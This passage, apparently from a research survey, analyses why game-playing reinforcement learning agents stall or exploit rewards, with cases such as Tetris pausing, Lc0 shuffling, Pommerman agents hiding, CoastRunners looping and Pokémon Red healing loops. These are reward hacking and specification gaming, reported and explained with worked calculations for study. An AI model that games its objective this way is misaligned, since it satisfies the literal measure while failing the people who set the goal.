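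Kostrikov and colleagues had already found a weakness in that formula. Early in training, the discriminator can easily tell the clumsy agent from the expert, so nearly every reward is negative and agents commonly learn to end the episode quickly. Jena and colleagues assume a discriminator that already rewards every correct move, so their argument does not cover this stage. Their grid games are also short, which probably made the early stage easier to get through.

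### The program that paused Tetris

Murphy's program, which left Tetris paused permanently, also derived its objective from a recording of a person playing. A Nintendo console has 2,048 bytes of working memory, and games store values such as the player's position or number of lives at fixed addresses in it. The program did not use the picture or the sound. Murphy assumed that winning means numbers in memory go up, so the program searched the recording for the addresses where they did.

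Single addresses were not enough to track progress. When Mario finishes level 4 of world 1, he moves to level 1 of world 2, so the level number falls even though he has advanced. The program therefore looked for lists of addresses and compared their values in dictionary order, by the first entry that differs. With the world listed before the level, 2-1 comes after 1-4. The program built many such lists, some from the whole recording, some from a tenth of it and some from frames spaced far apart. It weighted each list by how much higher its values were at the end of the recording than at the beginning.

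The program then searched for button presses that made the lists go up, looking between 50 and 800 frames ahead, or about 13 seconds at most. An hour of computing produced about 16 seconds of play.

Some of the numbers that increase during a game don't measure how well it is being played. Counters for frames and for the position in the music advance even when the player does nothing. During development, Murphy sometimes saw "press no buttons" replace every other plan, so he limited how common any one pattern could become. He suspects that a paused game looked like modest progress because the music counter was probably still running.

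Pausing helped the program in Bubble Bobble, a game about dinosaurs that trap monsters in bubbles. On its last life and in a bad position, the program paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds. During the pause, it kept discarding poor plans and generating new ones at random until it found a good one. It then resumed play and quickly killed three monsters.

In Tetris, the program did not complete a single line. It stacked pieces as fast as it could, regardless of whether they fitted, and Murphy thinks it did this because placing a piece earns a few points. When the stack was near the top, the program's search could reach the end of the game, and it paused the game.

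For a perfect maximiser of the program's objective, pausing was probably the right move in that position, since it avoided the visible loss and kept the counters running. But clearing lines also raises the score, so such a maximiser would be unlikely to have reached that position. Judged from the beginning of the game, the program therefore failed to find better play, even though its objective favoured delay by the end.

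Murphy tuned the program on Super Mario Bros. and then ran it on Tetris with the same settings. It played no practice games, and it paused because its search predicted that it was about to lose. People often retell this, incorrectly, as the story of a reinforcement learning agent that discovered, after losing many times, that it could avoid defeat by pausing. A reinforcement learning agent with a pause button would have a similar incentive, but it would first have to pause by chance and then learn the value of pausing from many games.

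### Won games that go on for another 150 moves

In chess the usual reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, without discounting, so a win in 50 moves is worth as much as a win now. An agent that maximises this reward perfectly never gives up a winning position, but it has no reason to win quickly. Only the fifty-move rule limits how long it can delay, since a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

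Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is an open-source chess program that learns by playing against itself, using the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its users noticed that it often moved pieces back and forth in won endgames, which they called "shuffling" or "trolling". Oliver Brausch, who wrote another chess program, posted an example from May 2020 in the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2018). Lc0 was playing White against Stockfish 11, a leading conventional program. Brausch judged the game won for Lc0 from move 40, but it did not deliver checkmate until move 192.

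Lc0 promoted a pawn to a rook when it could have had a queen, then let Stockfish take its last knight. That left a king and rook against a bare king, an ending that needs at most 16 moves. Lc0 took 49, and mated just before the fifty-move rule would have allowed a draw. Brausch observed the same pattern in other endgames: Lc0 gave pieces away without getting anything in return, and played well only when the rule was about to allow a draw. One would expect this from the reward, because losing the knight doesn't reduce it if the position is won either way.

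A weak player might also shuffle because it doesn't know how to win. Haque, Wei and Müller, in *On the Road to Perfection?*, provide evidence against this explanation. They tested a slightly later version of Lc0 on endgames with three or four pieces, using databases of perfect play to check its moves. With a strong network, Lc0 made no mistakes in king and rook against king, even without looking ahead. In king and pawn against king and rook, it made 196 mistakes in 5.5 million positions when using 400 simulations per move to look ahead. However, they counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result, so a move that only lengthened a win counted as correct. They left for future work the question of how often Lc0 lengthens a win and runs into the fifty-move rule.

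The developers responded by having the network predict the length of the game as well as its result. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) introduced this "moves left head", an extra output that estimates how many moves remain. The search could use it to choose the shorter of two wins, "hopefully reducing 'shuffling'". Brausch's game used the previous version. In the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, Karlson Pfannschmidt posted settings that made Lc0 favour the quickest win, and predicted that they would greatly reduce shuffling.

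There is little evidence that it worked. In *Lc0 Game Length*, a forum exchange from September 2021, Brian Richardson wrote that the new output did not seem to make Lc0 stronger but tended to reduce the trolling. One would expect no gain in strength, because tournaments score quick and slow wins equally. A contributor to the project's mailing list had written in March 2021 that Lc0 lacked the measurements and experiments to show whether the output had helped.

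The same discussion included a comparison with Go, where programs that are far ahead tend to play slack moves and give points away. Smith (2021), in *KataGo*, says the Go program of that name avoids this by giving the margin of victory a little weight alongside the result. He suggested that Lc0 might likewise value a mate on move 20 above one on move 197. Another participant objected that a preference for speed is worth little if it leads to fewer wins.

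Discounting can make an agent risk a certain win to finish sooner. With γ = 0.99 per move, a certain win in 50 moves is worth 0.61 times as much as an immediate one. An agent that perfectly maximises discounted reward would therefore give up the certain win for an immediate gamble with a 65% chance of winning and a 35% chance of a draw. A very small preference for speed does less harm, because it only affects the choice between moves that are almost equally safe.

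### Standing still because walking is hard to find

Humanoid is a simulated two-legged robot that earns 5 points for every time step it stays upright, plus a reward for moving forward. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) describes agents that learned to stand still for 1,000 time steps, which earns 5,000 points minus a small penalty for the effort of balancing.

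As in the grid games, the agent earns a survival bonus while it stalls, but here walking does not end the episode. A robot that walks without falling collects the same 5 points a step plus the forward reward, so a perfect maximiser would walk. Standing still is a local optimum, which is the paper's interpretation too. To prevent this, the experimenters subtracted the bonus from the reward during training.

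The bonus creates this trap because a robot that falls loses all the bonuses it would have earned by staying upright. Suppose the bonus is 5 points per step, walking earns 1 extra point per step, and γ is 0.99. Standing still is then worth 500. If the robot earns nothing after a fall, walking is worth more than standing only if it falls less than about once in 500 steps. With a bonus of 1, the threshold is about once in 100 steps. A robot that is just learning to walk falls far more often than either, so its first attempts lower its return.

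Removing the bonus can also keep an agent from learning to walk. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compares bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simpler two-legged walker. With 0, the agent failed to discover a basic gait and fell forward. With 5, it balanced but never took a step. The default of 1 gave by far the best results. A moderate bonus teaches the robot to stay up long enough to learn to walk.

A well-known case of an agent dying early also came from its failure to find a better strategy. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes a game in which a wolf hunts sheep. The wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep, and lost 1 point for hitting a rock and 0.1 for each second that passed. After 20,000 rounds of training, it ran straight into a rock. The story spread widely on the Chinese web, where many people saw in it their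 own exhaustion from work.

The wolf's objective was probably not as badly specified as the newsletter suggests, because hitting the rock was the best choice only for a wolf that could not hunt. Ignoring discounting, a sheep caught after n seconds earns 10 − 0.1n, which beats the rock's −1 for any n below 110. A wolf that never catches anything has lost a full point after ten seconds and does better to hit the rock. One of the designers blamed too little training, and with more of it the wolf did learn to catch sheep. The time penalty still contributed, since it made giving up attractive before the wolf had learned anything else.

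### Pacing before the first push

Some delays that look like stalling improve the agent's play. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small warehouse. It cannot pull them, so a single wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained an agent that loses 0.1 on every step, earns 1 for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level. Despite the step penalty, the agent often walked in a circle back to where it had started without touching a box.

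The network carries a memory from one step to the next, so it can keep computing while its character moves. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the agent paced in circles to gain time for planning. They trained simple models to read the agent's plan for where to push each box from the network's internal activity, then scored these plans from 0 to 100 against what the agent later did. The agent tended to pace when its plan was poor. On hard levels, the plans scored 51 at the start of a circle and 68 at comparable moments without one. The plans also improved faster during circles, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60 otherwise.

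They also let the network compute without moving, by showing it the same picture repeatedly and ignoring the moves it chose. Six such steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles and raised the success rate by 4.7%. When they retrained the agent with an option to do nothing for a smaller penalty than moving, it stood still in many of the places where it would otherwise have circled. They acknowledge that some circles may be accidents, but most seem to help the network plan.

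A rough calculation shows why training would favour the habit. Pacing for six steps loses the agent 0.6 points. A typical solution takes about 30 steps, which loses 3 points, and finishing earns 10, for a net score of 7. If the agent makes a level unsolvable, the episode runs to the limit of 120 steps and the agent loses 12 points. Success is therefore worth about 19 points more than failure, so six steps of pacing raise the expected score if they increase the chance of success by a little over three percentage points.

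This pacing is not stalling under the definition if progress in the agent's plan counts as well as progress on the board. An observer who sees only the screen cannot tell whether the agent is planning or stalling. A practical check is to let the agent think without using up game steps, as Taufeeque and colleagues did, and see whether the delay disappears.

Under the perfect-maximiser test, pacing would count as a failure to find something better, because a maximiser with unlimited computing power would find the solution at once and never pace. But pacing may be the best policy available to this network, which has a fixed amount of computation per step. The comparison is fairer if the imagined maximiser has the same computing power as the real agent.

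The same network also circles when it has made a level unsolvable and has nothing left to plan, and it continues until time runs out. Here the agent really is stalling, because each step brings a penalty of 0.1 wherever the character walks and, unless another box can still reach a target, no choice earns more than any other.

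## Inactivity learned from repeated failure

The humanoid robot that stood still earned points reliably by standing, and stopped earning them whenever it tried to walk. In a game against an opponent, a tie can hold an agent back in the same way. A win earns more than a tie, but if every attempt to win ends in defeat, tying by doing nothing is the highest-scoring behaviour the agent has tried.

### The break-even win rate

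Suppose a win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the agent can secure a tie by keeping out of trouble. If it plays on, it wins with probability p and otherwise loses, so its average reward is

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

This is more than 0 only if p is above one half. An agent that wins fewer than half of its games therefore earns more from a safe tie. (If playing on can also end in a tie, the agent needs more wins than losses.) For any rewards W, T and L for a win, a tie and a loss, playing on is better when

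$$p>\frac{T-L}{W-L}$$

Scoring a tie as −0.5, for example, would lower the break-even win rate to one quarter.

Discounting doesn't change this threshold if wins and losses take equally long, but it raises the threshold if losses come sooner, as they often do. If γ is 0.99 and a win takes 100 steps longer than a loss, the win counts for 0.37 times as much as the loss, and the agent has to win about 73% of its games for playing on to be better than stalling.

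The p in these formulas is the agent's current chance of winning, which training might raise. If even the best play wins less than half the time, the tie is the best result available. In most of the cases in this section, however, an agent that maximised the same reward perfectly would play on and win, so the tie is only a local optimum for the agent in training.

A simple model shows how an agent gets stuck there. If the agent plays on with probability q and otherwise takes the tie, its average reward is q(2p − 1). This average changes with q at a rate of 2p − 1, which is negative while p is below one half, so training makes the agent play on less often. It changes with p at a rate of 2q, so the agent's skill improves more slowly the less often it plays on. If training adjusts p and q equally fast, the agent escapes only if p + q starts above one half. Skill usually grows much more slowly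 than a habit of avoiding something. If it grows a hundred times more slowly, even an agent that begins by always playing on must already win more than 40% of its games to escape.

### Bombs that kill the player who places them

*Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018) presents a research version of the console game Bomberman. Four players start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board, shut in by wooden walls. On each step a player moves, stays put or places a bomb, which explodes ten steps later and destroys any wood or player within reach. The last player or team left wins, and a game that reaches 800 steps is usually a tie.

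In Pommerman, a player has to use bombs to leave its corner and to kill opponents, but a beginner who places a bomb usually loses. Resnick and colleagues warn of a local optimum in which the agent protects itself by never placing bombs. *Automated Gaming Pommerman* (2019) describes a DQN agent that hid in a corner or between walls and neither explored the board nor placed bombs.

Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how likely an agent that moves at random is to kill itself with its own bomb. They assume that the agent has just placed its only bomb and is standing on it, and that nothing else on the board moves. In each of the nine remaining steps, the agent can stay put or try to move in one of four directions, which gives 5⁹, or about two million, possible sequences. The sequences that put the agent on a given square at step t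 are those that had it on that square or a neighbouring one at step t − 1 and then took an action that left it on the given square. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was, and an agent that has stepped off the bomb cannot step back onto it. The agent's chance of killing itself is the share of sequences that end in the flames.

On a typical starting board, this chance was 39%, 38%, 46% and 38% for the four corners. It was 16% even on an empty board, which is the best case. In the worst case, the agent places a bomb with a long blast at one end of a corridor, and only one of the two million sequences leads to safety.

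An agent often needs several bombs to clear a path to its opponents. If each bomb kills it with probability x, it survives k bombs with probability (1 − x)ᵏ. With x = 0.4 and eight bombs, which Gao and colleagues call a common situation, that is 1.7%. An agent that survives has still earned nothing, because the reward for winning comes only when its opponents are dead. Even if it always won after surviving, it would have to survive all eight bombs half the time to reach the break-even win rate of one half. That requires a risk below about 8% per bomb, and the risk under random play is about five times as high.

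Agents learn to stop placing bombs because they are often penalized for a bad bomb ten steps after placing it, while the benefit of a good one comes much later, if at all. As they place fewer bombs, they also get less practice at running away from them, which is the skill that would make bombs safe to use.

An agent that never places bombs is not always stalling, however. SimpleAgent, the rule-based opponent that comes with the game, sometimes traps itself. *Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) reports that it is not hard to train an agent to win without bombs by standing diagonally to SimpleAgent, so that SimpleAgent gets stuck on its own bomb. This trick does not work against other kinds of opponent. Such wins also make the reward deceptive, because training reinforces whatever the agent was doing when its opponent blew itself up.

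### Removing the fatal moves

Gao and colleagues propose action pruning as a remedy, in which a small program removes suicidal moves before the agent chooses. For each move, the program counts the steps the agent would then need to reach a square outside the range of every bomb. It deletes the move if the first bomb covering the agent's new position would explode before the agent got there. The program checks bomb placement the same way, so the agent can place a bomb only where it has a way out. On a fully visible board with no moving bombs or opponents, the program never deletes the best move. When the agent sees only part of the board, the program treats the rest as walls.

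The agents first trained with PPO against opponents that never moved. Without pruning, the agent's success rate was still zero after five days and 5,000 rounds of 80 games each. It failed even though the reward included small bonuses for blasting wood and for moving to squares it had not visited recently, meant to discourage camping. With pruning, the agent learned to win, both alone and in a team of two.

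They then tested the pruned agents against SimpleAgent, which the agents had never met in training, playing 300 games in each of two formats. Alone against three SimpleAgents, an agent won 42% of games, drew 14% and lost 45%. A player only as good as SimpleAgent would win at most a quarter. In teams of two against two, the agents won 70%, drew 6% and lost 24%. Some of these wins may have come from SimpleAgent trapping itself. Motionless opponents can't trap themselves, so the comparison with them is stronger evidence that the agents' own bombs were the obstacle.

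Pruning gives the agent knowledge of the rules that it would otherwise have to learn, and it works only if someone can write a program that recognises a fatal move. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) uses a less specialised safeguard. The agent trained on 24 copies of the game running in parallel, and a short search chose the moves in one of them. The network was trained to imitate those moves as well as to earn reward. The search looked ahead by playing out 75 random continuations per move, enough to avoid many immediate deaths. On a smaller board with two players, the agent learned faster than one trained without the search. Doubling the number of continuations did not help, probably because a slower search produces fewer examples to imitate.

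Opponents can be hard to kill even when an agent can use bombs safely. The Skynet agents, which also used pruning, won about 70% of games against motionless opponents but never reached 20% against opponents that moved at random, avoided danger and placed no bombs. Nearly all the other games were draws, which earned 0, and Gao and colleagues cite this as one reason learning was slow. Because these agents seldom lost, attacking no longer scored worse than hiding, but the reward was still sparse.

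### StarCraft II agents that hid or only mined

The same year they released their StarCraft II software, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents on the full game against the easiest of its ten built-in opponents. They tried three network designs, rewarding each either for the result of the game or for the change in Blizzard's running score. For each method, they did 100 training runs with different settings. Each run lasted 600 million steps, or more than six years of game time at about three actions per second. A game that reached 30 minutes counted as a tie.

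None of the agents learned to win a game. The most successful agent trained on the game's result avoided constant losses by using the ability of the Terrans, one of the game's three factions, to fly their buildings. A player loses only when all of its buildings are gone, so the agent lifted its buildings out of the enemy's range and waited for the time limit. A tie earns one point more than a loss and was the best result the agent could reach, but this strategy brought it no closer to winning.

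Most agents trained on the running score kept their first workers mining and built nothing. Spending the proceeds on units or buildings leaves the score unchanged, so it earned them no immediate reward. A policy that maximised this score would at least have built more workers, which soon mine more than they cost. Mining with only the original workers was therefore a local optimum even for the running score.

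A smaller test supports this explanation. In one of the practice games, the only goal was to collect resources within a time limit. Only the best agent learned to build additional workers, and it averaged 3,978 points, compared with 6,880 for a novice human player and 7,566 for a professional.

Pang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, showed that a learning agent could beat the built-in opponents. They replaced single clicks with common sequences of actions taken from expert games, and used one network for the base and another for fighting. Their best agent won over 99% of games against level 1, the easiest opponent, and 93% against level 7, the strongest that does not cheat. They used a small map, only two kinds of soldier and some hand-written attack instructions, so the task was much easier than the one in 2017. Their results also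 confirm that the running score is a misleading reward, because an agent trained on it could raise its score while missing the best moment to attack.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's later StarCraft II system, kept the reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, without discounting. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that its agents first learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games. The agents then trained in a league of current and past agents, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players. AlphaStar therefore overcame the problem mainly by starting from a policy that could already win games.

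### Tennis and Pitfall

In the Atari game Tennis, the agent gains or loses a point in each rally, and a beginner loses most of them. An agent that doesn't serve loses nothing. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* reports that random exploration brings far more negative than positive reward in this game, and that agents therefore learn to do nothing. A time limit doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that waits until the limit still scores 0, which is better than losing. An idle limit that ends the episode without a penalty fails for the same reason.

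Agents also learn to do nothing in Pitfall, in which the player runs through a jungle looking for treasure, even though the size of the rewards should encourage risk. According to *Go-Explore* (2019), a penalty can be as small as 1 point, while treasures are worth between 2,000 and 5,000. An attempt that either gains 2,000 points or loses 1 is worth making if it succeeds more than about once in 2,000 tries. Clipping turns these rewards into 1 and −1, which raises the break-even success rate from 0.05% to 50%. *Go-Explore* reports that clipping makes learning nearly impossible, and instead multiplies all rewards by 0.001, which keeps their proportions. Even with this scaling, the rewards would still be sparse for an ordinary agent.

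### Is caution reasonable for a weak player?

One could object that these agents are behaving sensibly, because a player who loses most fights should avoid them. In a tournament, the 2017 StarCraft agents would have done better by hiding their buildings than by attacking and losing.

If attacks keep failing, hiding is right for an agent whose skill is fixed, but training is meant to improve that skill. A person may be willing to lose fifty games of chess to learn how to win the next fifty. The standard objective leaves out this benefit because the return ends with the episode, so a failed attack counts as a loss and gets no credit for later wins it makes possible. Hiding can therefore be the best way to play the current game even though it is a bad way to improve.

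The objection is stronger when there is no better policy to learn. In *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks*, Mohan (2025) trained an agent to choose types of shot in a simulated tennis match. The agent won at least 98% of matches against opponents of medium skill, but it won them through long defensive rallies, which Mohan considers a flaw in the reward. The simulation's probabilities explain much of this. Before adjustments for fatigue and the opponent's skill, an aggressive stroke wins the point 16% of the time and loses it 15% of the time, while a defensive lob wins it 6% of the time and loses it 5% of the time. Otherwise the rally continues. An agent that only played lobs would win 6 points in 11, or 55%, compared with 52% for one that only played aggressive strokes.

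The agent also receives a reward of 0.05 for every shot that keeps the rally going, which makes lobs more attractive. An agent that maximised this reward perfectly would probably play defensively too, so the trained agent had not missed a better attacking strategy. To get more attacking play, the designer would have to change the simulation or the reward.

### Exploration, weaker opponents and self-play

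With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the break-even win rate is one half no matter how the agent trains. Changes to training can help by raising the agent's win rate toward one half, or by making the agent keep trying while its win rate is lower.

More random exploration makes the agent keep trying, but it can also lower its chance of success. Consider an agent that knows the only safe way out of the Pommerman corridor but picks one action in ten at random. It makes the right move with probability 0.92 on each of nine steps, so it escapes only 47% of the time and otherwise dies from its own bomb. It would do better to experiment with where to place bombs than with how to escape them, which is roughly what action pruning allows.

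Weaker opponents raise the agent's win rate directly. Pang and colleagues found that an agent trained from scratch against level 7 hardly improved, while one trained first against levels 2 and 5 did much better. They also found that a reward based only on the result worked about as well as a hand-designed one against weak opponents, but poorly against strong ones. Both findings fit the break-even account, since an agent that wins fairly often is rewarded enough to keep attacking and learns from its wins.

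In Pommerman, weaker opponents are not enough by themselves. The agents that never succeeded without pruning were already facing opponents that stood still, and it was their own bombs that killed them. Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, therefore combine easier opponents with a change in the reward. Their agent first meets opponents that stand still, then ones that move but place no bombs, and finally ones that do both at random. It moves on when it wins 55% of its games, just above the break-even rate. On each step it receives

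$$r=\alpha e+(1-\alpha)R$$

where e is a reward for exploring, R is the reward for the game, and α is 1 − tanh(1.2x), with x the average number of enemies killed per game. An agent that has killed nobody has α = 1, so it pays no penalty for blowing itself up. At an average of one kill per game, α has fallen to 0.17 and the game's reward dominates. If the agent gets worse when it meets a harder opponent, α rises again.

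This agent beat the motionless opponents after about five million steps. An agent whose α fell on a fixed schedule also got past them but then got stuck against the moving ones. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that a better schedule might have worked. After further training by self-play, their agent won 96% of its games against Skynet, but it still lost most games to programs that search ahead or whose team members communicate.

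Self-play matches the agent with an equal. Each player wins half of the games that have a winner, so on average playing on is worth as much as a tie, and any improvement by the agent makes playing on worth more. When an agent was struggling, AlphaStar's league similarly favored evenly matched opponents, choosing each with a probability proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent. This probability is highest for an opponent that the agent beats half the time, and zero for one that it never beats.

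Identical agents can still learn to be inactive through self-play. If one of two identical Pommerman agents places a bomb and dies, the one that stayed in its corner wins, so both can learn to stay there. Self-play also does not guarantee that either player will discover a good strategy. In a simplified test with one map and one faction, Vinyals and colleagues trained a version of AlphaStar without any human data, half by self-play and half against earlier versions of itself. It reached a rating of 149 on a scale where a player that never acts is rated 0, compared with 418 for the game's "Very Easy" opponent and 1,540 for the version with full use of human data. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) concludes that even with a strong league, a system would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies without some prior knowledge.

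## Repeatable points, bugs and other exploits of game mechanics

Some agents are active for the whole episode and may earn more reward than a person would, but make no progress in the game. This failure is harder to notice than hiding or standing still. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 examples of agents that satisfied the literal objective without achieving its purpose, many of them from games.

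Agents can exploit a game in three ways: by collecting the same points repeatedly, by using a bug in the game or the emulator, or by using a tactic that the rules allow but nobody foresaw. The StarCraft II agent did the last of these when it flew its buildings out of reach to force a tie. These categories overlap, since a bug can also be a source of endless points.

### Points that never run out

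OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the game's aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but it awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The experimenters used this score as the agent's reward, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappear after a boat knocks them over, and it turned in a large circle, timed to hit them just as they came back. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite repeatedly catching fire, crashing into other boats and driving the wrong way.

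According to OpenAI, circling earns a higher score than is possible by completing the course in the normal way. Even an agent that maximised the score perfectly would therefore not race normally, so more training would not have sent this boat to the finish line.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate steps, which suggests that the experimenters added them. But OpenAI says they were the game's own score. The game's designers could count on human players wanting to win the race, but the agent was rewarded only for points.

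The value of a loop depends on the discount factor. If each lap takes L steps and pays r, then going round forever is worth

$$\frac{r}{1-\gamma^{L}}$$

counted from the first payment. For laps of 100 steps, this is about 1.6 times the value of a single lap when γ is 0.99, and 10.5 times when γ is 0.999. Designers who raise γ so that an agent can learn from a late reward, as in Skiing, therefore also make any loop in the game more attractive.

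Experimenters can create a loop themselves by rewarding progress without charging for its reversal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The goal lay 1,000 metres from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024). Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account of the first experiments, in which the agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away from it. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. (Some retellings have it circling the goal.)

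Riding in a circle with a radius of 50 metres brings the bicycle 100 metres closer to a distant goal on one half of the lap and takes it 100 metres further away on the other. If the reward was proportional to the distance gained, with no penalty for moving away, ten laps earned as much as riding all the way to the goal, and the agent could earn more by continuing to circle.

Klassen illustrates the problem with a row of squares. Each move loses the agent 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100, but the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 point. Without discounting, repeating this eventually outweighs any prize, as a survival bonus does. With γ = 0.99, the back-and-forth is worth only about 51, so the agent does better by going to the goal.

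In a story often told alongside the bicycle one, a simulated soccer player received a reward for touching the ball, since possession matters in soccer. It learned to stay next to the ball and touch it as often as possible. If a touch earns 0.01 and a goal earns 1, a player that touches the ball ten times a second earns as much as a goal every ten seconds, without the risk of losing the ball to a defender on the way to the goal.

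### Dying for points

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that earns points by eating seed and by knocking out the coyote that chases it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a known exploit in which the agent kills itself at a precise moment on level 1. The game then makes it repeat part of the level, where it earns more than it would on level 2.

Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum in which a human player would never get stuck. Level 2 takes a long time to master, so at first it is worth less to the agent than more time on level 1. But an agent that keeps dying on level 1 gets little practice on level 2, so level 2 remains worth less. Pommerman agents that stop placing bombs get stuck in the same way.

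Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, found a similar trick in the Atari game Q\*bert, where the player completes a level by hopping around a pyramid of platforms to change the colour of each one. They trained their agents with an evolution strategy rather than a policy-gradient or value-based method. In each round, the program makes 798 copies of the network, randomly alters each copy's parameters and has each copy play a game. It then updates the network using a weighted average of the changes in the 50 best copies. The program ranks copies by total game score, without discounting or clipping, so points from a loop count in full until the episode reaches its limit of 25,000 steps.

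One of these agents gathered some points at the start of the game and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed it and died too. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so it could keep repeating the cycle.

In Alien, an agent picked up an item that makes the player invincible, went to the place where enemies appear and killed them as they arrived. It could not tell when the invincibility ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues link this behaviour to their use of unclipped rewards, which lead the agent to pursue whatever earns the most, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective. Clipping rewards can also cause problems, as in Bowling, where it taught agents to avoid strikes.

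### Four rewards in Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy role-playing game, shows how loops can arise even when every part of a reward looks sensible. The player catches creatures called Pokémon and trains them by fighting. *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) used PPO to train agents on roughly the first fifth of the game. In this part, the player beats Brock, the first "gym leader", crosses a maze-like cave called Mt. Moon, and reaches Cerulean City, home of the second gym leader, Misty. The agent presses one button every 24 frames. An episode lasts 10,240 steps, plus 2,048 more for each event the agent completes.

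The main objectives take a person hours, so Pleines and colleagues added up four rewards for intermediate progress. An event, such as an important battle or a step in the story, earns

$$R_{\text{event}}=2$$

and each position on the map that the agent has not yet visited in the episode earns

$$R_{\text{nav}}=0.005$$

The healing reward depends on how much health the agent's party of up to six Pokémon regains:

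$$R_{\text{heal}}=2.5\,\sum_{i=1}^{6}\left(h_i'-h_i\right)$$

where hᵢ and hᵢ′ are the fractions of full health that the i-th Pokémon has before and after healing.

The level reward depends on the combined level S of the party:

$$R_{\text{lvl}}=0.5\,\min\!\left(S,\ \frac{S-22}{4}+22\right)$$

Each additional level earns the agent a reward of 0.5 until its Pokémon's levels total 22, about the strength needed to face Misty, and 0.125 after that. The lower rate discourages the agent from fighting weak wild Pokémon forever.

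With these numbers, completing an event earns as much reward as visiting 400 new positions or restoring 80% of one Pokémon's health. The table shows what happened when Pleines and colleagues changed the rewards or the starting Pokémon. The percentages are shares of test episodes, and the last two columns give averages per episode. Each agent row combines five training runs, which often differed widely, so small gaps between rows mean little.

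| Player | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty | Positions visited | Heals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skilled humans | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1,997 | 23 |
| Squirtle, all four rewards | 99% | 85% | 27% | 4,275 | 13 |
| Squirtle, no level reward | 95% | 79% | 31% | 4,560 | 12 |
| Squirtle, no healing reward | 99% | 91% | 7% | 5,637 | 1 |
| Squirtle, no navigation reward | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35 | 0 |
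| Squirtle, navigation reward × 10 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 3,284 | 0 |
| Bulbasaur, all four rewards | 95% | 0% | 0% | 2,283 | 399 |
| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 97% | 26% | 0% | 4,787 | 9 |

Without the navigation reward, the agent stayed near its starting point and reached no milestones. With a navigation reward ten times larger, an event earned only as much reward as 40 new positions. The agent did little except explore, and avoided even battles and menus because they used up steps.

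Agents with the larger navigation reward visited fewer positions than the ordinary agents. Beating Brock opens up more of the map, and every event extends the episode, so an agent that skips battles limits its own exploration. An agent that gave more weight to distant rewards would have fought Brock for the extra exploration alone. These agents, however, trained with γ = 0.997, which discounts a reward 2,048 steps away to about 0.2% of its size, so extra time at the end of an episode added almost nothing to their discounted return.

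The healing reward hindered progress most when the agent started with a Pokémon called Bulbasaur. The agent reached Mt. Moon in 94% of episodes but never reached Cerulean City on the far side. Mt. Moon is a cave full of wild Zubats, which use a move called Leech Life to drain Bulbasaur's health and restore their own. Bulbasaur has a similar move, Leech Seed. The agent learned to let Bulbasaur and a Zubat drain each other in nearly endless battles, and it received a healing reward each time Bulbasaur regained health. Shortly before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a Pokémon Center, the game's hospital, and received another healing reward.

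Pleines and colleagues expected the agent to earn the healing reward by gaining a level, visiting a Pokémon Center or using a potion, all of which help the player progress. They had not accounted for moves that heal during a battle. The underlying fault, as with the bicycle, is that the agent earns a reward when health goes up and loses nothing when it goes down. If losing health had carried a penalty equal to the reward for regaining it, a round of draining and healing would have earned about zero, which is the idea behind potential-based shaping.

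It is hard to tell whether the Zubat loop was the best policy for this reward or only a local optimum. Pleines and colleagues put the agent's effective horizon at about 333 steps, while human players took nearly 6,000 steps to get from Brock to Cerulean City, so rewards in the city could hardly outweigh the steady reward from healing. But the way through the cave includes battles that count as events, and an optimal agent might have won those before starting the loop.

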